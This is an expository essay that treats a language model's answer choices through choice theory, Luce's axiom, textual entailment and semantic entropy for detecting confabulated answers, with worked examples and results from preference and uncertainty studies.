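# Semantic equivalence classes as the outcomes of language model choice

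## Strings, menus and the rules of probabilistic choice

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. A user who asks one for the capital of France may get "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". These wordings give the same answer, but each has its own probability. A semantic equivalence class, or semantic class for short, is a set of wordings that share a meaning and so count as one outcome. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) built such classes to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. They did not go on to treat the classes as the alternatives in a choice. Describing a model's output as a choice requires this or some other way of listing the alternatives.

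### From scores to strings

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far (the context), the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the probability of token i in context x as

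P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x)/τ)

Here u_i(x) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user can set.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. The top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards zero, and all three probabilities approach one third as it rises without limit.

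To write an answer, the model draws one token, adds it to the context, computes new scores and draws again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. A string is one complete sequence of this kind. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(s | x) = p(s_1 | x) × p(s_2 | s_1, x) × p(s_3 | s_1, s_2, x) × …

If "It's" has probability 0.4 as an opening, "Paris" has 0.95 after it and the end marker has 0.9 after that, the string "It's Paris" has probability 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.34. Longer strings tend to be less probable. Five tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.59, and twenty to 0.12, so a full sentence can be much less probable than a one-word answer with the same content. The number of possible strings also grows exponentially with length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion sequences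 of two tokens.

### Menus and Luce's choice axiom

Economists and psychologists who study choice begin with a menu, the set of alternatives from which someone chooses. In the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Choice theory*, for example, a commuter can drive, ride as a passenger or take the train. In the standard models, a menu is finite and its alternatives are mutually exclusive, as Statistics How To's *Discrete Choice Models* explains, so the commuter can pick only one.

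A probabilistic choice rule assigns each alternative on each menu a probability, and the probabilities on any one menu add up to one. The best-known rule comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in the 1950s. Under Luce's choice axiom every alternative a has a fixed positive weight v(a), and the probability of choosing a from menu A is its share of the total weight:

P(a from A) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum runs over every b in A

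Luce's own formulation describes a choice made in two stages. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) states that the probability of choosing a from A equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller set B that contains a, times the probability of choosing a from B alone. The two versions are equivalent if no alternative has probability zero. Suppose driving has a weight of 3, the train 2 and riding as a passenger 1. The commuter drives with probability 3/6, or 1/2, when choosing from the full menu. In the two-stage version, the choice falls on driving or the train with probability 5/6, and the commuter drives with probability 3/5 when choosing from those two alone. The product is also 1/2.

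Independence of irrelevant alternatives follows in one line. Divide the formula for a by the formula for b, and the total weight cancels:

P(a from A) / P(b from A) = v(a) / v(b)

The right-hand side depends only on the two alternatives being compared, so the odds of driving rather than taking the train are 3 to 2 whether or not a lift is also available. This condition is strong, and it is least plausible when the menu contains near-duplicates of one alternative.

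The axiom can be tested only by comparing choices across menus. Any set of positive probabilities on a single menu satisfies it, because the probabilities themselves can serve as the weights. Even several menus may not be enough. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, describe an experiment with four alternatives that offers only the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. No result from those pairs could contradict the axiom. Adding the menu {a, b, c} makes a contradiction possible, because if a is chosen over d more often than b is, the axiom implies that a cannot be chosen less often than b from {a, b, c}.

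Softmax has exactly Luce's form, with exp(u_i/τ) as the weight of token i. Within one context, restricting the vocabulary to a few tokens and renormalizing their probabilities does not change the odds between any two of them. Adding an option to a prompt changes the context and may change every logit, so softmax does not guarantee independence of irrelevant alternatives across prompts. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat it as a hypothesis to test.

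### Random utility

Luce's rule also describes a decision maker who always takes the best option but whose valuations fluctuate. In a random utility model each alternative has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the decision maker picks the alternative with the largest total. For softmax the totals are

U_i = u_i + τ ε_i

where the disturbances ε_i are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve also known as the double exponential.

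In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) gives a short proof that this works, which he credits to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time Y_i with rate 1. At temperature 1, the total for alternative i is therefore log(v_i/Y_i), where v_i is exp(u_i), so the alternative with the smallest Y_i/v_i has the largest total. Y_i/v_i is also an exponential waiting time, with rate v_i. The chance that alternative i has the shortest waiting time is v_i divided by the sum of the rates, which is Luce's formula.

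Yellott also showed that when every menu has two alternatives, some other independent, identically distributed disturbances give the same choice probabilities as the Gumbel distribution. When menus of three are included, no other distribution does.

Every softmax has a random utility form, including the one a language model uses to choose the next word of a recipe, so the form alone is not evidence that the model has stable preferences.

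### Sorting strings into classes

Treating several strings as one alternative requires a rule for which strings go together. The rule must partition the strings, which means putting each string in exactly one class. If classes overlapped, a string could belong to two alternatives, and the alternatives would not be mutually exclusive.

An equivalence relation always yields a partition. Write s ~ t for "s means the same as t". The relation is an equivalence relation if it has three properties:

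- Reflexive: s ~ s for every string.
- Symmetric: if s ~ t, then t ~ s.
- Transitive: if s ~ t and t ~ r, then s ~ r.

Let the class of s be the set of all strings t with s ~ t. By reflexivity, each string is in its own class, so every string is in some class. Suppose the classes of s and t share a string r. Then s ~ r and t ~ r. By symmetry r ~ t, so s ~ t by transitivity. Any string equivalent to t is therefore equivalent to s, and the reverse holds by the same argument, so the two classes are the same.

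Transitivity is the property of an equivalence relation that most easily fails. For example, "within a centimetre of the same height" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. A chain of people who each match their neighbour can run from the shortest in a crowd to the tallest, so the relation does not partition the crowd into classes.

### Textual entailment

Computer scientists usually test whether two texts mean the same thing by checking for mutual entailment, where each text entails the other. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined textual entailment in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), the record of a competition for programs that recognise it. A text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. For example, "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails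 "Peugeot manufactures cars", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Two correct translations of the same sentence should entail each other.

The first competition asked only whether entailment held. A version with three labels followed in 2008, according to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

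| Label | The second text is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | definitely true | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | possibly true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Their corpus holds about 570,000 labelled pairs. Five people labelled each of some 57,000 of these pairs. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of them, but all five agreed on only 58%. Some disagreement arises because readers make different assumptions. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences report the same sinking, but is neutral towards it if they may report different ones.

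An entailment judge is a model that assigns these labels. It may be a classifier trained on pairs like Bowman's, or a general language model prompted for the task. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, prompts such a model to give one of the three labels and an explanation.

Logicians use the word more strictly, so that a text entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the text is true. Mutual entailment in that sense is always an equivalence relation, but in the everyday sense it may not be. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) point out that for any ordinary reader "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France", although Paris could in principle come to belong to another country. They conclude that textual entailment depends on context and is not transitive.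 One reason it is not transitive is that Dagan and his co-authors count very probable inferences as entailments, and two very probable inferences can combine into one that is merely likely. Grouping strings by mutual entailment may therefore not produce a partition, and the grouping method needs some way to handle the cases where transitivity fails.

### Entropy and the missing menu

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948. For outcomes with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, it is

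H = −Σ p_i log p_i

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers the question about France's capital with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is about 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, because the probabilities have not changed. But if the two Paris strings are grouped into one class, the classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. The entropy of the distribution over semantic classes is called semantic entropy. The model and its string probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the two entropies differ only because the outcomes are defined differently.

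Information theory and choice theory both take that list as given. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, assumes a set of possible messages and treats their meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe the menus in a data set as "chosen by nature or the experimental designer". An experimenter can choose a menu for a language model by printing two options, A and B, and asking for a letter. But when a model answers an open question, it has no printed menu, only an enormous number of strings, each with a probability.

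There are four views on what counts as an alternative when a language model chooses an answer. The most literal treats each string as an alternative, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different choices. The second treats meanings as the alternatives and groups strings that entail each other into one class. On the third, which answers differ depends on the purpose of the question. "Paris" and "Lyon" may be the same answer for someone choosing a country to visit, but different answers for someone booking a hotel. The fourth holds that sameness of meaning comes in degrees, and so rejects sharp classes.

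## The view that the strings themselves are the alternatives

The simplest way to define a language model's alternatives is to treat each string it can output as a separate one. Each string is identical only to itself, so the strings form a partition even though entailment can fail to be transitive. Anyone with access to the logits can compute a string's probability exactly, without drawing samples or using a second model to judge which answers share a meaning. Researchers also don't have to defend a way of grouping the strings.

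### A forced choice between labels

The case is strongest when each option is a single token, as in Buchanan and Foster's setup. Economists can't observe people's utilities, so they have to infer them from choices. In the random utility form of softmax, logits take the place of utilities, and for a language model with public weights, one pass through the network gives the logit of every token. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them, so it measures how strongly the model favours one over the other.

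To read the logits as preferences, Buchanan and Foster add an assumption, that the logit of token i in context x is

u_i(x) = κ V_i(x) + ζ(x)

where V_i is the utility of the option, κ is a positive constant and ζ is a term that all tokens in the prompt share, so that it cancels in every comparison. Whether V_i stays stable from one prompt to the next is a question for experiment.

Their prompt describes two portfolios for the coming year and asks for the preferred one, "A or B only". In one example, A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B has 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token should be a label. They gave such menus to twelve models that answer without extended reasoning. Seven were open-weight, and they read the logits of these directly. The other five were proprietary, and they estimated the probabilities for most of these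 from repeated queries. They also presented menus with the two portfolios swapped, and in most of the tests this let them subtract any fixed advantage of one position.

Six indices, each between 0 and 1, test whether the choices behave like preferences:

- Completeness is the probability that the output is one of the labels on the menu.
- Reflexivity tests whether two identical portfolios get equal probability. The index is 1 minus the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum.
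- Monotonicity tests whether a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk gets the higher probability.
- Transitivity tests whether a model that favours a over b and b over c also favours a over c.
- Continuity tests whether the odds pass through even as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than another to better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives tests whether the odds between two portfolios survive the addition of a third that is worse than both. If the log odds change by D, the index is 2/(1 + exp|D|).

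Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other averages were:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
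| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Reflexivity and independence are the weakest. A reflexivity of 0.001 means that one of two identical portfolios gets about 99.95% of the probability because of its label or position. Adding the inferior option changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2 when the independence index is 0.920, and by a factor of about 15 when it is 0.122.

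Buchanan and Foster argue that the failure of reflexivity has no economic cost, because the buyer gets the same portfolio either way. Their appendix shows that the bias also affects menus where the portfolios differ. If a model picks the same position before and after the portfolios are swapped, position has settled the choice. The open-weight models never did this when one portfolio was plainly better, but they did in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% when the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. Changing the prompt also changed reflexivity, which rose from 0.088 to 0.725 for Ministral when the options were presented as a compact table and fell from 0.797 to 0.173 for Gemma 2 after a neutral rephrasing. When four of the models reasoned before answering, the position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one.

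The models' rankings of portfolios are therefore fairly stable, and all twelve models are averse to risk. The strength of their preferences, which the logits were supposed to measure directly, is much less stable.

### The completeness index

Softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so in the strict sense the alternatives to "A" include "B", "The" and an asterisk. The completeness index adds up the probabilities of the tokens on the intended menu C(x):

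completeness = Σ P(i | x, τ), where the sum runs over every i in C(x)

The total probability of the menu can't reach exactly 1 at a positive temperature, because softmax gives every token some probability. Llama 3.1 (70B) puts about a quarter of its probability outside the menu. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses a similar quantity for answers grouped by meaning, and calls the probability outside the declared answers "unexpressed mass".

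Even this calculation involves some grouping. A vocabulary usually has several tokens for one label, such as "A" with and without a space in front. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all tokens that match the label, ignoring spaces and capitalization. Llama 3.1 has seven such tokens for A. Few people would object to this rule, and it needs no entailment judge, but it is justified by the fact that the seven tokens mean the same thing in this context. On a strict version of the string view, they would be seven rival options.

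### When every wording is a rival

Without labels, the competition between wordings is much harder to ignore. Suppose a model is asked for France's capital and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, "It's Paris" 0.20, "France's capital is Paris" 0.15 and "Rome" 0.30, with the rest spread over other strings. "Rome" is the most probable alternative, although the wordings of the right answer are together twice as probable. Length makes this worse, because raw probabilities can favour short answers, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*.

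Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it loses probability to "Bathtub", a more common way to express the idea that isn't on the list. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" on the list.

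Their correction divides out how common a string is in answers of that kind:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

The generic prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "puddle" has probability 0.01 after the bath question and 0.001 after the generic prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.002 and 0.00001. The score is how many times more likely the question makes each answer, so "whirlpool bath" is chosen with a score of 200, against 10 for "puddle".

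To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions. For the question of why a bar closed, GPT-3 assigned "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In natural logarithms, this makes the first answer about 55 times as probable as the second, although the times differ by only half an hour. They then scored the same string, saying that the bar closed, given each reason, and its log-probability was about −12 both times. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) applies the same idea with models that process text from right to left and score the question given each answer.

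With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. The gain was smaller on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7%. The correction lowered accuracy on some tests, including ARC Easy, another set of science questions, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Researchers still use the correction, for example on three benchmarks in *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025). But there are several rules for scoring strings, and they often disagree. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three of these rules picked the same option only about 58% to 63% of the time.

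The correction has a more basic limitation for a theory of choice: its scores are not choice probabilities, since they can exceed 1 and don't add up to 1. The formula also never adds the probability of "Bathtub" to that of "Whirlpool bath". It can improve the ranking of the listed strings, but it does not give the probability that the model's answer is a bath of some kind.

Later work has found the same competition elsewhere. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes it in probability estimates, where "heads" competes with "the coin landed on heads". Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, trace it to training. After the words "practice the following sun", a base model gives "protection" and "safety" a probability of 32% each, but ordinary training rewards only the word that occurs in the text and lowers the other's probability as if it were wrong. Their method adds a reward for the shared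 meaning and spreads it over the possible wordings. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) similarly pools the probabilities of words such as "placed", "attached" and "put" when they fit the same sentence. Both methods keep the model's tokens but make meaning the prediction target.

### More probability on the list

If unlisted wordings take probability from the listed answers, an obvious remedy is to make the model assign more probability to the listed ones. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They measured the total probability of the listed answers, which extends the completeness index to full strings. The remaining probability is an upper limit on how much the synonyms can take.

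The limit on how much probability synonyms can add can be enough to show that grouping them wouldn't change the result. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every other string were a synonym of "puddle", their combined probability would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. This check doesn't require a list of synonyms, so it is useful to anyone who wants to avoid judging meaning.

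Wiegreffe and colleagues ran six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters and included one solved example, the models put nearly all their probability on the listed answers, but higher probability on the list did not always come with higher accuracy. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, but −0.84 for OPT 30B, which was trained only to predict the next token. The two can diverge because most of the probability on the list comes from seeing the options. Showing the models the options without the question raised that probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points, but raised accuracy by about 12.

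A high completeness index therefore shows mainly that a model has learned the format. In Buchanan and Foster's table, for example, Qwen 3 (14B) has a completeness of 1.000 but a reflexivity of 0.001.

### Who writes the menu

Defenders of the string view can reply that a labelled menu avoids the whole problem. If the options are printed and the answer is a letter, "Paris" and "It's Paris" no longer compete, and a long option is at no disadvantage to a short one. Wiegreffe and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They calculated that competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of predictions when instruction-trained models were given the options and two solved examples in the prompt. Under those conditions, the 2021 correction generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models.

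In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) measured how often a model's preference between its top two options came more from the options themselves than from the question. This happened about 50% to 60% of the time when models scored full answers without seeing the alternatives, and dividing the scores by answer length did not help. It still happened 20% to 40% of the time when the prompt listed the alternatives with labels.

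Labels also work better for some models than for others. Qian and colleagues judged scoring methods by how steadily and clearly they tracked a model's progress in training. Labelled menus won 20% of their comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters and 38% for three larger models. Full-text scoring without a list still won 61% for the larger models. Two evaluation setups, one with labels and one without, ranked six Norwegian models largely in reverse order. The setups also computed and combined the scores differently, so the labels may not be the main cause.

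An option letter may also misrepresent what the model would have written. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models favoured particular option labels regardless of content, and in which the most probable first token often matched a different option from the one the model then gave in words. According to *GYROval* (2026), a survey-style test of cultural values, forced choice systematically changes models' answers compared with open formats, though researchers disagree about the direction of the change.

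The larger problem is that the experimenter chooses the options. Someone who writes "A: Paris" and "B: Rome" has decided that every wording of "Paris" counts as one answer and that "Lyon" is not an option. This might matter little if the odds between two options did not depend on the rest of the list, but that condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is one of those that Buchanan and Foster found weakest. The strength of preference they measure depends on both the model and the experimenter's list, and it can't show which alternatives the model would have distinguished in an open answer.

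## The view that meanings are the alternatives

On this view, answers with the same meaning count as one alternative, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one alternative and "Rome" is another. The probability of an alternative is the total probability of its wordings. Grouping answers this way stops wordings of the same answer from competing for probability, and it doesn't require a list of options beforehand.

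Kuhn and colleagues published a working version of this grouping for question answering in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined it and tested it on more models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Both teams wanted to flag questions that a model is likely to get wrong, so treating the classes as options in a choice needs a separate argument.

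### How the classes form

The method starts by sampling about ten answers to the same question from the model, changing only the random seed. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty answers and found no significant improvement beyond ten.

An algorithm then sorts the answers into classes:

1. The first answer starts a class.
2. An entailment judge compares the next answer with the first member of an existing class, and decides whether each of the two entails the other.
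3. If entailment holds both ways, the new answer joins that class. If not, the judge moves on to the next class.
4. An answer that matches no class starts a new one.

Suppose the model gives five answers to the question about France's capital:

| Answer | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | nothing | starts class 1 |
| It's Paris | Paris | joins class 1 |
| Rome | Paris | starts class 2 |
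| France's capital is Paris | Paris | joins class 1 |
| London | Paris, Rome | starts class 3 |

This takes five comparisons, while comparing every pair would take ten. The shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so an answer that matches one member of a class matches them all. Real judges make mistakes and sometimes break transitivity, so the classes can depend on the order of the answers.

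The judge reads each answer together with the question, because a word such as "Paris" makes no claim on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a classifier with about 1.5 billion parameters, as the judge. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 instead.

### From classes to probabilities

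The probability of a class c, given the question x, is the sum of the probabilities of its strings:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), where the sum runs over every string s in c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the class probabilities:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), where the sum runs over every class c

For Kuhn and colleagues' Paris example, the two entropies work out as follows:

| Outcome | Probability p | −p log p |
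|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Entropy over strings** | | **0.94** |
| "Paris" or "It's Paris" | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Entropy over classes** | | **0.33** |

The missing 0.62 is uncertainty about wording. When the model answers Paris, it picks between two wordings with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9, a choice with an entropy of 0.69. It answers Paris 90% of the time, so this choice contributes 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. In general, the entropy over strings equals the semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within a class, so merging strings cannot raise the entropy.

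In practice nobody can add up the probabilities of every string in a class, because a sample contains only a few of them, so the two papers estimate the entropy in different ways. Kuhn and colleagues average −log P(c | x) over the classes in the sample, which counts a rare class as much as a common one. In the Paris example, this average is 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues weight each class by its probability, as the definition of entropy does.

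Before weighting the classes, Farquhar and colleagues replace each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If the three tokens of "It's Paris" have probabilities 0.4, 0.95 and 0.9, their product is 0.34 but their geometric mean is 0.70. Two wordings with that mean would give their class a total of 1.4, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale the class totals to add up to 1. A class's rescaled total is no longer the chance that the model gives an answer with that class's meaning.

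The discrete version of semantic entropy avoids this problem by counting answers:

P(c | x) ≈ (number of sampled answers in c) / (number of sampled answers)

If nine of ten answers name Paris and one names London, the classes get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version predicts errors about as well as the other, and it works for models that return only text. It also suits a theory of choice better, because it estimates how often each meaning comes up, as an economist might count a commuter's trips by car and by train. The frequencies still depend on the sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but at each step they considered only the 50 most probable tokens, and of those kept only the most probable ones needed to cover 90% of the probability.

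### A looser rule for biographies

Farquhar and colleagues also checked individual claims in biographies written by GPT-4, using a looser test. They grouped two answers together if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, and called this a "non-defeating" check. They used DeBERTa to compare the answers here, and the looser rule makes up for its tendency to miss some entailments.

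Mutual entailment puts "a physicist" and "a nuclear physicist" in different classes, because not every physicist is a nuclear physicist. The looser rule merges them, which may be sensible when the aim is to catch false claims, since the two descriptions don't conflict.

But the looser rule is not an equivalence relation, even with a perfect judge. "She was born in France" is compatible with both "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in Lyon", and each of these entails it, but they contradict each other. The algorithm puts all three answers in one class if "France" comes first, but gives "Lyon" a separate class if "Paris" does. This is tolerable in a warning score, but it is hard to defend a menu whose options depend on the order of the sample.

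### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a given passage. They drew ten answers to each question and counted the classes:

| | Classes when the model was right | Classes when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.89 | 3.89 |
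| CoQA | 1.27 | 1.77 |

A model that gets a question wrong therefore tends to scatter its answers over more meanings. AUROC measures how well this scatter signals a wrong answer. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for length-adjusted entropy over strings.

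The margin was wider in the 2024 paper. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. They withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few mistakes with them. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings. Prompting the model to judge whether its own answer was true scored about the same as string entropy (0.698), as did a classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal states (0.687). The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

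In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions with high semantic entropy. Their method cut the rate of false answers by up to 30.1% for full-sentence answers and up to 8.7% for short answers, compared with earlier methods of training models to abstain.

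Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in some samples and the wrong one, KRAS G12D, in others. If it gave G12D every time, all the answers would fall into one class and the entropy would be zero, as it would be for a model that is always right.

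### Semantic entropy in 2026

Consistent errors have proved to be the method's main weakness. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen methods on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, every sample fell into one class for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced false answers. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, so on some sets it was no better than chance. Pawar and colleagues formed their classes by the similarity of the answers' numerical representations, without an entailment judge, so these figures are not a direct test of the original algorithm.

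The method still does well with mutual entailment and smaller models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Semantic entropy averaged 0.826, compared with 0.801 for a classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer will be right. The classifier was better only for Qwen3 4B, which gave many right and many wrong answers with near-zero entropy. Combining the two signals usually worked better than semantic entropy alone.

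Semantic entropy performs somewhat worse than newer methods in broader comparisons. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with five samples per question. On open-ended questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.761, while several methods that use degrees of similarity between answers, without sorting them into classes, averaged about 0.78. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, found that two such methods performed best overall among the 21 they tested.

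One of the best methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison, with an average of 0.825, prompts the model to list several candidate answers with a probability for each. The list must include "None of the above", and the probabilities must add up to 1. A reply might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of the above 0.15. Wang and Zhang repeated this five times, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the stated probabilities within each group. Without the repetition the method averaged 0.771, so much of its advantage came from combining several lists, which required judging which answers had the same meaning.

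### Reading the classes as alternatives

The best argument for treating semantic classes as the alternatives is that they ignore differences nobody cares about. A traveller who asks for the capital of France doesn't mind whether the answer is one word or a sentence. In the earlier example, "Rome" was the most probable string, but when meanings are the alternatives, Paris is twice as probable as Rome, and the traveller would hear the two answers in that ratio.

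Grouping strings into classes by meaning also makes the outcomes mutually exclusive, as most models of choice assume, at least in the sense that each string belongs to only one class. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the outputs of most machine learning systems already exclude one another. An image classifier that assigns a picture to class 17, for example, has not assigned it to class 29. Two different strings, however, can give the same answer. Even after grouping, the contents of different classes may be compatible. "In France" and "in Paris" fall into different classes under mutual entailment, but both can be true.

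The other advantage is that nobody needs to write the menu in advance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that older methods of measuring uncertainty assume a fixed set of outputs, which semantic methods replace with a space of meanings. This answers the main objection to labelled menus, that the experimenter chooses the options.

In one example, Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. Its answers included controlling a growth pathway, regulating cell movement, suppressing a step in the formation of reproductive cells, and regulating fat metabolism. An experimenter writing a multiple-choice question about this protein would probably not list those four options, but sampling shows both what they are and how often each one occurs.

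Grouping strings by meaning does not change the model. Once the grouping is fixed, the probability of each meaning is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to the strings in that class. Anyone who accepts that a language model chooses between strings with certain probabilities must therefore accept that it produces each meaning with the corresponding total probability.

### What error prediction leaves open

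None of this shows that the model chooses between meanings. The main evidence for semantic entropy is that it predicts errors, and a partition of outputs by meaning can do that even if its classes are not the alternatives the model chooses between.

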